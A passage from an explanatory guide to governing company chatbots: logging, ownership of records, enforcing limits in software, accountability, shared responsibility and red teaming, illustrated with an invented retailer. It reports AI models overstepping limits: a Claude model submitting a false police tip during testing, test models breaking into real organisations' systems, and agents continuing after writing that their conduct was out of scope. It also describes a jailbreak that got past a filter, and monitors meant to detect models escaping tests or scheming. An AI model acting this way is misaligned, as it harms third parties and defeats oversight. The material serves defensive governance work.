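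If the thresholds were too low, the CISO would phone the chair every week, and the chair would stop treating the calls as urgent. The retailer can test the thresholds by applying the table to last year's incidents. If the table would have produced 20 calls, the thresholds are too low. If it would have produced none in a year when a chatbot did real harm, either the thresholds are too high or the retailer didn't find out about the harm until much later.

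## Who records and reviews what the chatbot does

The retailer's one-page sheet about the leaked prompt left open whether anyone had read other customers' orders before the company switched off order lookup. Whether the company can find out depends on what the assistant recorded while it was running. Engineers call the ability to see and reconstruct what an LLM application received, decided and did "observability". A company has to build it before an incident, because it can't record conversations after they have happened.

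### What to record

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Deloitte in Italy, sets a minimum for these records: the text sent to the model, its replies, its tool calls, the queries sent to the retrieval system and the identity behind each exchange. An investigator will also want the retrieved text, because a query shows only what the application searched for, and someone may have edited the files since.

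| Record | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| User and session | Who was signed in and which messages belong together |
| Messages and replies | What the user asked for and what the chatbot showed them |
| System prompt version | Which instructions applied that day |
| Model version | Whether the provider or vendor had changed the model |
| Retrieved content | Whether injected text came from a document, and which other conversations included it |
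| Tool calls | What the chatbot requested, through which account, and what came back |
| Guardrail decisions | What the filters blocked and what they let through |
| Human approvals | Who approved an action, when, and what they could see at the time |

These records are much less useful if nobody can link them to each other. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, which gives every step of a request a shared identifier, so an investigator can follow the request from the first message to the last tool call, even when one agent passes work to another. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of events, since Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

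### The same investigation with and without records

Suppose the invented retailer kept everything in the table for 30 days, and its assistant looked up 90,000 orders in that time. An analyst compares the customer signed in for each lookup with the customer who placed the order and finds 64 mismatches. In 23, someone looked up an order placed by another person at the same address. The other 41 all come from one session on a Sunday night, nine days before the CISO wrote the sheet and just outside the seven days that staff had already checked.

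The analyst now reads that conversation. The user spent 20 minutes getting around the rule about other people's orders, and the filter blocked six messages before passing the seventh. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a run of refusals followed by a success as a classic sign of an attack in progress. The application had retrieved only the returns policy, so the attack came from the user and not from text planted in a document. If it had come from a document, the analyst would have had to search for every other conversation that included that document.

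The records also show that the vendor had moved the assistant to a new model two days before the attack. The analyst can replay the messages on both models to check whether the change was responsible. But the same malicious text may work in one session and fail in the next, as Meghnagi and colleagues point out, so a replay can't establish what happened, and the stored conversation is better evidence.

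By Thursday's update, the CISO can report that one person read 41 customers' names, addresses and orders, and can give the general counsel a list of those customers. The weakness is older than the records, and the CISO can't say what happened in the months before they begin.

Now suppose the retailer kept only an ordinary web server log, with times, internet addresses and codes showing that requests succeeded. The order database has a log too, but the assistant uses one account for all customers, so the log shows that account reading 90,000 orders but not who asked for them. Nobody can identify the 41, so the general counsel has to choose between writing to everyone whose order the assistant opened and writing to nobody. Meta had a milder version of this problem after its password-reset fault, when it could give Nebraska only an upper bound on the number of people affected.

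### Why ordinary security monitoring misses these incidents

Most large companies have a security operations team, which watches for signs of attack such as malware, stolen passwords and unusual network traffic. The Sunday session showed none of these signs. The user signed in with their own password, the assistant used the account it was supposed to use, and the server reported success. Meghnagi and colleagues write that, on the network, a chatbot revealing another user's data is "just another API call". The PocketOS deletion would also have looked normal, because the agent used a valid token.

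Security staff have to watch what the chatbot does with its access. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest looking for unusual sequences of tool calls, jumps in the number of documents retrieved, and replies that seem to list data in bulk. They also suggest filters that check a message's meaning as well as its wording.

The retailer could have used a simpler measure, an alert whenever the assistant opens an order that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer. It would have gone off less than once a day for people at the same address, and 41 times on the Sunday. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it would also catch a mistake by the model. But someone has to think of it beforehand, and customer service staff are the most likely to know that couples look up each other's orders.

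Staff who use an LLM to read the logs may find that its safety training makes it refuse to analyse hostile text, so Meghnagi and colleagues advise arranging access to another model in advance. The logs may also contain injected instructions, which could mislead the model.

### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

A company can keep good records and still miss an incident if nobody reads the right ones. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test by its maker, Anthropic. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the test required the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

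The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* dates the tip to 11:27 p.m. on 18 July and quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description", but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

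The site marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with other cases that had "minimal real-world impact", which seems a fair description of the damage. The police objected most to the delay, which they called unacceptable.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that, according to police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it, so a faster reporting rule could have saved nine days at most. ITmedia's Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice to 8 October, after technical checks, which makes little difference.

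The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip from the start. Fortune reports that the police found it in the site's records once they knew to look. Anthropic had the transcript, the stored log of what the model did, and began a large review of transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip. The review uncovered a more serious problem. Models in cybersecurity tests had broken into real organisations' systems, in incidents that Anthropic traced back as far as April. ITmedia explains that the review first concentrated on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and only later extended to tests that use live websites, so it had not yet reached the transcript containing the tip.

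For the same reason, an outsider should ask what a review covered before accepting its result. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs it had reviewed covered, and whether the three incidents found were the only ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search brought the total to four.

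People can't read 481 million transcripts, so software has to do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search stored transcripts. It also describes a live filter that alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That filter might well have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the agent was meant to be online and was only filling in a form.

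Anthropic was testing a model, not running a customer service chatbot, and few companies have its expertise or as many records. A retailer has fewer conversations to search, but it also has fewer people to search them and may not have given anyone that job.

### What surveys say about visibility

Survey evidence on how well companies can see what their AI systems do is weaker than the figures in circulation suggest. Meghnagi and colleagues cite *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey by their own firm, Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject. In the survey, 74 percent of organisations expected to use AI agents at least "moderately" by 2027, while 21 percent said they had a mature governance model for them. Their article doesn't give the survey's sample size.

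The 21 percent figure measures companies' opinions of their own governance, which covers much more than records, so it doesn't show how many companies can reconstruct an incident. A board would learn more from a count of its own company's systems. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest reporting logging coverage to the board, and the retailer could add a line to its dashboard showing that 6 of its 11 chatbots and agents record everything in the table. An even better check is to pick one conversation from last month and ask staff to reconstruct it by the end of the day.

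### Who should own the records

Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident: security operations, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that if nobody settles who does what, "no one responds". Many companies also depend on a vendor, which may hold most of the records.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it has reason to overlook |
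|---|---|---|
| Security operations | Alerts from the whole company, so it can connect an odd chat with an odd login | Strange conversations that match no known attack, since most are innocent and each takes time to read |
| Platform or AI engineering team | Prompts, versions and tool calls, because it builds the recording | Its own mistakes, including gaps in the recording |
| Product owner | Complaints, refunds and what a normal conversation looks like | Problems that would take a popular chatbot offline |
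| Vendor | The same fault appearing at several customers | Faults that could cost it contracts or lead to claims |

The engineering team is the obvious choice to produce the records, but it may not notice when they stop. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off certain safety filters, along with logging, on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Missing logs don't trigger an alert unless someone has set one up. The retailer could compare the number of model calls on its provider's monthly bill with the number in its own records, which would expose a gap that large within weeks.

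In a company of the retailer's size, engineers should probably produce the records and security operations review them, with the product owner's staff helping to decide what counts as unusual. The CISO should be accountable for both jobs, because the records may show that the chatbot should be switched off, and the product owner, who benefits from it, shouldn't decide whether anyone looks. The case for choosing the product owner is that they already answer for the chatbot and understand its conversations. The CISO has an interest in good news too, so internal audit should occasionally try to reconstruct a conversation from the records itself.

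The furniture shop has no security operations team. It could manage with one member of staff who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations a week and checks every refund the chatbot paid.

### Getting the vendor's records

If a vendor runs the chatbot, the contract determines what the company can see. The company should ask for searchable records, not just the vendor's summary. Ideally, the vendor would continuously send copies to storage the company controls. If it won't, the contract should specify which records the vendor keeps, for how long, and within how many hours it must hand them over. It should also require the vendor to stop deleting records as soon as the company reports an incident.

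The contract should also require the vendor to give notice when the model or the vendor's part of the system prompt changes. Vendors may resist sharing their instructions, in which case a dated version number is a reasonable compromise, provided that the vendor keeps the full text for an investigation. The model provider's records matter too, but the vendor can pass on only what its contract with the provider allows.

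Many buyers rely on a clause that requires the vendor to report incidents quickly. The reporting period usually begins when the vendor discovers the problem, so in the Philadelphia case it would have excluded the first 72 days. A company that holds the records can check them for problems itself.

### Stored conversations as a privacy risk

People tell chatbots about their health, debts and divorces, even when making routine requests. The more complete a company's chatbot logs are, the more it has to lose if someone steals them. Privacy law may also limit what it can keep. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating the logs as sensitive data, with tight control over who can read them, fixed deletion dates, and personal details masked where possible.

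Recording chatbot conversations has itself led to claims. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that chatbots figured in 5 percent of the web privacy claims in the insurer Coalition's 2025 report. Customers relied on a 1969 Florida wiretapping law. They alleged that the chatbot's provider had intercepted their conversations with the website's owner without consent, and that the opening message should have told them about the recording.

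Coalition analysed nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025, so 5 percent of the web privacy claims among them is at most ten claims. That is too few to show how common these claims are, and they cover only Coalition's customers. But Coalition says lawyers have found strategies they can repeat across websites, which makes each new claim easy to bring. A clear notice before the first message costs little and directly addresses the complaint. Because the claims were about the provider's access, the contract should also bar the provider from using conversations for its own purposes.

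Insurers may want companies to log more, although some customers are suing over logging. Panos Leledakis, who runs the IFA Academy and belongs to a US association of insurance advisers, told Andrews that insurers are starting to look at whether companies disclose, log and audit AI outputs, though this is not yet a standard test.

Deleting everything quickly would reduce the privacy risk but destroy evidence. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted the Philadelphia transcript about six weeks before it found the tip. A 30-day log would also have lost the start of the six-week fault in Meta's support chatbot.

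The retailer can ease the conflict by keeping a short record of tool calls for a year and the conversations themselves for 90 days, or longer if an alert has gone off. The analyst found the 41 lookups from that short record, by comparing account numbers with order numbers, without reading any conversation. The short record is still personal data, and the general counsel may shorten both periods. After 90 days the retailer could still find out whose orders a stranger had opened, but might never learn how the stranger did it.

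## Who sets and enforces the chatbot's limits

The retailer instructed its assistant in the system prompt to show customers only their own orders, and one user got past that rule in 20 minutes on a Sunday night. The order system could have blocked all 41 lookups, but nobody had configured it to.

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says that "a prompt is not a control." Its example is the July 2026 tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Some agents reportedly wrote that their conduct was out of scope or harmful, but continued. Those tests were an extreme case, because some safeguards were off or ineffective and some tasks encouraged the agents to find another route. Even so, a model can state a limit correctly and still cross it, so a company has to enforce important limits in software the model can't change.

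The system prompt is still useful because most customers aren't attackers, and good instructions keep ordinary conversations from running into the enforced limits. For example, the prompt can tell the assistant not to promise a refund until the payment software has confirmed it.

### Controls along the message's path

Enforcement can start when the customer signs in. In the repaired version of the retailer's assistant, the application takes the customer's identity from the login session and attaches it to every request. When the model requests an order, the order system compares the order's owner with the signed-in customer and refuses if they differ. Nothing typed in the chat can change the identity, because the model never handles it. The assistant's account also follows the principle of least privilege, meaning it has only the access its job requires. It can read an order's contents and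 delivery status but not edit them. Deloitte says companies now have to ask who or what can access something, when, "and on whose behalf". The retailer's old shared account didn't show the order system which customer a request was for.

Guardrails also run outside the model, but most rely on estimates, so exact checks are more dependable where the company can write them. For example, the retailer could block any reply that contains another customer's order number.

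Before running a tool for the model, the application should check the request against a list of approved tools and destinations. A destination is anywhere the chatbot can send information, such as an email address or an outside website. Meta's password-reset fault was a destination problem. Thoughtworks adds that helper agents should never get wider permissions than the agent that started them.

Human approval suits actions that the company can't undo, such as deleting an account. The approver should see the facts from the company's own systems, because a manipulated model may write a misleading summary. If the retailer sent all 300 of its daily refunds to staff, at two minutes each, the reviews would take ten hours a day, and staff would probably start approving refunds without checking them. The retailer therefore requires approval only for refunds above $100.

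A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds, so the payment software also needs a daily limit on their total value. In its last drill, the retailer took six days to notice a harmful action. If the daily limit were $10,000, an attacker could take at most $60,000 in that time. Once the limit is reached, refunds should go to staff instead of failing, or an attacker could use it up just to block honest customers' refunds.

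The last control is a stop switch. The retailer's security staff can stop the assistant by disabling its accounts in the order and payment systems. This works even if the vendor can't be reached, and staff can stop one tool while the others keep running. Whoever uses the switch also needs a list of half-finished tasks, such as a refund that the software has paid but not recorded against the order.

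An off switch that depends on a person is slow. CoSAI, an industry coalition, gives an example response time of ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The PocketOS agent deleted its database in nine seconds, so an off switch can't replace permissions and caps. CoSAI expects companies with highly autonomous agents to test the switch monthly or after each deployment. The logs should show whether the switch and the other controls ran.

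### What a false alarm costs, and who pays

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 chats a day and its guardrail wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate ones, or about 1,000 customers a day. If 20 of the day's chats are attacks and the guardrail catches 18, fewer than two in 100 blocked chats are real attacks.

The 1 percent may instead be a rate per message. If the guardrail checks six messages in each chat and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a chat is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9 percent. The guardrail would then interrupt about 5,900 customers a day. Buyers should ask the vendor which rate it is quoting.

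When the filter is too strict, the product team deals with the complaints, phone calls and abandoned purchases, while the security team is blamed for a breach. Each team can be right about how changing the filter would affect it. Security staff who loosen it take a risk and gain nothing, and product staff who tighten it lose sales to prevent a breach that may never happen.

The retailer can at least estimate both costs in dollars. Its assistant handles 10,000 chats a day, so a 1 percent rate blocks 100. If a fifth of those customers phone instead, at $6 a call, the calls cost about $44,000 a year, before any lost sales. In the earlier loss estimate, the filter saved $600,000 a year, but only $60,000 once the retailer had limited what the assistant could do. Subtracting the cost of the calls leaves $16,000 a year to pay for the filter. The product team's case for loosening the filter therefore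 depends on a check that a different team runs in the order system.

The application can pass a suspicious chat to a member of staff, or apply the strict filter only when the assistant is about to use a tool. Both settings are less disruptive than blocking everything suspicious.

### Who holds each decision

Deloitte advises companies to name a business owner, a technical owner and a risk-oversight owner for each significant AI use, and to decide in advance who can approve, pause or restrict it. It says the CISO should define the security controls without becoming the default owner of the business result. Thoughtworks says every agent needs a real person in charge, because accountability "cannot sit with a committee, a vendor or the model." Both firms sell this kind of advice, but it is sensible because a committee can't respond quickly when a chatbot fails overnight.

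This is the author's proposal for the retailer's assistant.

| Decision | Final say | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Write the limits, including the refund cap and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Head of customer service | Product staff, with the CISO and general counsel |
| Enforce the limits in the order and payment systems | Chief information officer | The engineers who run those systems |
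| Run the guardrails within the agreed false-alarm rate | CISO | Security staff and the vendor |
| Approve launch, and later each new tool or model | Head of customer service | The CISO confirms which controls work, and the general counsel checks the contract |
| Accept the residual risk in writing | Head of customer service up to the board's loss limit, audit committee above it | The CISO supplies the estimate |
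| Stop the assistant or one tool | CISO | Whoever is on duty in security operations |
| Restart it | Head of customer service | The CISO confirms what has changed |

Launch approval causes the most argument. A CISO with the final say has a reason to refuse, because they get the blame if the launch goes wrong and little credit if it goes well. A head of customer service who decides alone is judging their own project. The table therefore has the CISO sign a statement of which controls work, what the pre-launch tests found and what is missing, and the head of customer service sign the decision to go ahead. If something goes wrong later, the signed statement shows which problems the CISO had reported before the head of customer service approved the launch.

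It should be easier to stop a chatbot tool than to start one. Keeping order lookup off costs the retailer $40,000 a week, so an unnecessary eight-hour stop costs about $1,900. An attack that reaches customer records costs about $2 million. Given those figures, the person on duty should be able to stop a tool without asking anyone.

Michael Petrov, who runs Digital Edge Ventures, wrote in an SC Media column that companies need to understand a risk before they accept it. A written acceptance helps by making someone describe it. After the repair, the retailer's might read:

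> I accept the remaining risk of running the customer assistant with order lookup. The order system now refuses requests for other customers' orders. An attacker who takes over a customer's account could still see that customer's orders, and the filters will miss some attacks. The CISO estimates an average loss of $250,000 to $500,000 a year while attacks stay at the level we have seen since our instructions leaked. That is below the board's limit of $2 million. This acceptance ends in six months, or sooner if we add a tool or the vendor changes the model. *Head of customer service*

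Without an end date, an acceptance can outlast the model, the vendor and the person who signed it. Small acceptances can also add up. If the owners of the retailer's 11 chatbots and agents each accepted $500,000 a year, the total would be $5.5 million, although nobody had signed for more than the limit. The board has to say whether its $2 million covers each system or all of them together, and the CISO has to keep the running total.

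### Where the table breaks

The table covers chatbots that the retailer decided to launch. A supplier can also add an AI assistant to software that the retailer already uses, such as its helpdesk system, and switch it on in a routine update without anyone at the retailer approving it. Petrov asks who reassesses the risk when a vendor changes its model or how it handles data, and in many companies probably nobody does. The retailer can require in its contracts that new AI features arrive switched off. If a supplier refuses, the person who manages the contract should check the release notes and treat each new AI feature as a launch.

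Staff also adopt tools that nobody approved. Petrov points out that a company may forbid employees to enter confidential information into public AI systems but have no way of knowing whether they obey. CoSAI makes the company that uses the tools accountable for finding them, and suggests monitoring network traffic and departmental spending on AI subscriptions. Once the company finds a tool, the head of the department that uses it should be responsible for it until someone approves it or shuts it down. That gives department heads a reason to report tools early.

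More of the table's assignments fail when a vendor runs the chatbot. According to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, the vendor of a finished AI product is responsible for its default safety filters and system prompts, while the customer controls which data goes in and who has access. The retailer's CISO therefore can't really "run the guardrails", and the vendor can change them overnight. The problem is growing. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders at large organisations, run from December 2025 to February 2026, 63 percent said they had become more reliant on vendors over the past year. The retailer still controls the points where the assistant connects to its own systems, which is another reason to enforce limits in the order and payment software.

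### How provider and deployer share responsibility

Cloud companies have long published shared responsibility models, tables that show which security tasks are the provider's and which are the customer's. CoSAI approved its version for AI on 26 May 2026. It divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model. It also works through a case similar to the retailer's, in which prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data.

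| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | How easily the base model falls for prompt injection, and publishing its known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Keeping one customer's systems separate from another's |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data |
| Deploying company | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and having incident procedures |

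This list is useful in an argument after an incident because people can ask a separate question about each party instead of one question about blame. A company that builds its own chatbot is both the application developer and the deploying company, so it is responsible for most of the list.

CoSAI holds a company responsible for the system prompt if the company built its chatbot on a cloud platform, and holds the application's developer responsible if the company bought a finished product. Oracle adds that a company that writes extra instructions into a finished product has to secure them. The retailer's assistant runs on instructions from both the vendor and the retailer, so the contract should specify who is responsible for each set.

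CoSAI's stated principle is "exactly one accountable party per activity", but its framework's summary grid marks many layers as shared. For the most autonomous agents, the framework has the platform that runs the agent share accountability with the application's developer, while the deploying company answers for the boundaries. The framework leaves penalties to regulation and contracts, so a retailer that wants the vendor to pay for a failed guardrail has to write that into the contract.

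Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* uses only three layers (platform, application and usage), which makes it easier to show a board, but it covers the model's maker in less detail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) spreads 247 control objectives across five supply-chain roles and gives each agent an owner, who is accountable for everything it does and can't transfer that accountability. That rule fits the view of a customer whose address has leaked, who dealt with the retailer and may never have heard of the vendor.

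### What official guidance expects

NIST's framework describes what a company should achieve, and CoSAI presents its own framework as a companion that shows who does it. A company can follow NIST's framework closely and still have to choose who is responsible for the work.

The UK government's cyber agency, the NCSC, wants the owners of a residual risk to know about it, which helps only if the company has already decided who they are. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), goes further for the firms it supervises. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime allocates regulated activities to named individuals, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, found this approach robust where AI supports a person's decision. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark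 Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports a possible gap where people only approve or observe what the AI does, because the regulator may struggle to tell who was responsible in practice. A manager who clicks "yes" on a stream of refunds would be an example. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on senior managers' accountability by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

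The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued the most practical text of the three on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that boards and senior management must oversee AI risk with clear accountabilities, and can use existing committees if those work. A financial institution stays accountable for AI that a third party built or runs. If it can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. It can do so quickly only if someone already has the right to stop the service. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that this covers chatbots, and that each institution needs an inventory of its AI uses that names the people accountable.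 Low-risk uses such as proofreading emails need only a basic policy. The guidelines take effect in stages from October 2027, and MAS plans to consult on further guidance for AI agents that year.

None of this binds the retailer, but the inventory would cost it very little, and two of its 11 chatbots and agents still have no named owner.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

In an essay of 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should manage AI models the way they already manage people who have powerful access and might do harm. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reasoning that engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to particular code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. Like a capable insider, a model can make mistakes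 or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. Nadella therefore argues that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, whatever its provider promises.

Nadella's seven principles include tamper-proof records, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. Another is that no model should check its own work. If the retailer's guardrail filter and its assistant use the same model, an attack that works on one may well work on the other. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a transaction but can't approve or execute it.

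*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) had already argued in June that the danger from misaligned models inside US government agencies can look the same as the danger from human staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes had not adapted. The argument also suits Microsoft, which sells tools for managing identity and access, but it is still a good one for a company like the retailer because it fits the assistant into existing procedures. The assistant gets an account in its own name, with the head of customer service as its manager. Someone reviews its access every quarter and closes the account when the retailer retires the assistant.

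Comparing a chatbot to an insider has limits. Insider programmes often look for motives such as debt or resentment, but a chatbot has none that a security team could detect. A dishonest clerk can copy a few files in an evening and may be held back by fear of dismissal, while a fooled assistant can repeat the same mistake in thousands of chats with no such restraint. The retailer can give a good employee more access after a few years, but past good behaviour is much weaker evidence for trusting a model that the vendor may replace next month.

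## Who tests the chatbot by attacking it

Before the retailer launches a chatbot, the CISO signs a statement of which controls work and what the tests found. Tests that only check whether the chatbot answers customers correctly reveal little about what a thief could make it do. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its failures before other people do.

People use the term "red teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent cases and research and argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater". A director who hears that a vendor "red teams" its chatbot should ask what the testers attacked, how long they had and what they found.

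### How an exercise runs

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team worked. The models the team tested are long out of date, but a company can still follow the same steps.

Testers first agree on what they may attack. The retailer gives them a copy of its assistant with the same model, instructions, guardrails and tools, connected to invented customers and a dummy payment account. Attacking only the model wouldn't show whether the order system refuses requests for other people's orders. The vendor has to agree in writing because it owns some of the systems, and someone must be on call to stop the test.

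The next step is the threat model, a list of who might misuse the system, how, and with what result. Microsoft's team starts with the result and works backwards. For the retailer, the worst results are a stranger reading customer records and a run of false refunds. Advice that injures a customer also belongs on the list, although it can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's testers act as honest users as well as criminals. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when someone has deliberately tried to get it.

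Both people and software test the chatbot by attacking it. Microsoft's free tool, PyRIT, generates variations on a test, runs them in bulk and scores the replies, which helps show how often a failure occurs. People decide which risks matter and notice when several small weaknesses add up to a serious one.

The testers should agree on what counts as a success before they start. An assistant may write "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund, so the retailer should score refund attacks from the payment records. The wording of replies is harder to score. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a second LLM can judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team relied on experts.

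At Microsoft the red team only finds the risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them, so testers don't evaluate their own fixes. If the retailer's testers got the assistant to open another customer's order, the engineers should add a check in the order system instead of blocking the testers' wording.

After the repair, the testers attack again. Suppose an attack worked in 10 of 50 tries. Even if the repair did nothing, ten new tries would all fail about 11 percent of the time, so the retest needs at least as many tries as the original test. The testers should also replay ordinary customer conversations, because a repair can block honest customers. Microsoft's team repeats the attack and repair several times. It doesn't expect to make any system foolproof, so it aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

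### How it differs from a penetration test

Many companies already pay for penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a network or an application. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that ordinary vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. But a tester who gets one harmful reply from a chatbot may not know how often it would recur, why it happened, or whether others would agree it was harmful. Reporting that an attack worked in 4 of 50 tries is therefore more useful than reporting only that the chatbot is vulnerable. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by describing people without giving their gender, generating 50 images for each description and labelling the images by hand.

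Some harms have nothing to do with security. Microsoft's testers posed as distressed users in long conversations with a chatbot, and worked with psychologists and other specialists on guidelines for judging its replies. A furniture retailer might test what its assistant tells a parent whose child is trapped under a fallen wardrobe. Anyone who has answered the retailer's phones would think of testing this, though a penetration tester might not.

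Chatbot test results also go out of date sooner. The retailer's vendor moved the assistant to a new model two days before the Sunday attack, so any earlier test would have been run on the old model. The retailer can save every attack that has worked and rerun them whenever the model, the instructions, a tool or a source of documents changes. Each rerun might take an afternoon. The retailer could also run a full exercise once a year and before the assistant gets any tool that can do lasting damage.

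A chatbot still needs conventional security testing. In one AI application for processing video, Microsoft's team found a familiar kind of flaw that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The flaw was in an outdated component rather than the model, and the engineers fixed it by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

### Choosing the testers

The table gives rough judgements for a company of the retailer's size.

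| Tester | Skill | Independence | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the chatbot | Knows its tools and instructions, but may not think like a thief | Very little | Low | Everything the vendor doesn't withhold |
| The security team | Strong on break-ins, mixed on LLMs | Some, though it may have picked the guardrails | Moderate | Most company systems |
| A separate AI red team | The best available in-house | Good if it doesn't answer to the product owner | High, all year round | The same, with more time to use it |
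| An outside firm | Varies, but it sees many companies' failures | Good, though it may want to be hired again | A fee for each exercise | Whatever the contract grants |
| A government institute | Deep, mostly on the most powerful models | Strong | Free to read, hard to commission | Usually the model, not the company's chatbot |

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the best-known government testers. OpenAI says it works with both. A retailer can read what they publish about the model its assistant runs on, but is unlikely to get either to test the assistant itself.

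Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* argues that many companies lack staff who can assess LLM flaws and rely on model suppliers who may not fix problems in the application. It adds that security teams often receive a nearly finished product and are pressured to approve it. Cobalt sells security testing, so it benefits from this argument. The point about timing is still convincing, because a tester who arrives a week before launch can find a serious flaw but probably can't get it fixed in time.

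If an outside exercise costs $50,000, testing all 11 of the retailer's chatbots and agents every year would cost $550,000, more than the $250,000 to $500,000 that the CISO expects to lose on the customer assistant. It makes more sense to hire outsiders for the few systems that can pay out money, delete data or open customer records. The security team can test the rest, and the teams that build the systems can rerun the old attacks after each change. Because the CISO runs the guardrails, internal audit should choose the outside firm at least every other year.

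The furniture shop can't afford any of this, but it can ask its vendor when outsiders last tested the chatbot, which model version they tested and which findings are still unresolved. Two members of staff could also spend an afternoon posing as difficult customers on a test copy.

### What outside testers may see and publish

An outside tester's independence depends heavily on the contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's own arrangements in unusual detail. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline. The payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what the testers publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. A company could use such a clause to correct errors in good faith or to remove bad news.

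On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research groups would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a non-profit evaluator, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

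Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

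The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, but it is far more than most companies give their testers. One term worth copying, from an agreement with Apollo, lets OpenAI redact confidential material but not a finding it dislikes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

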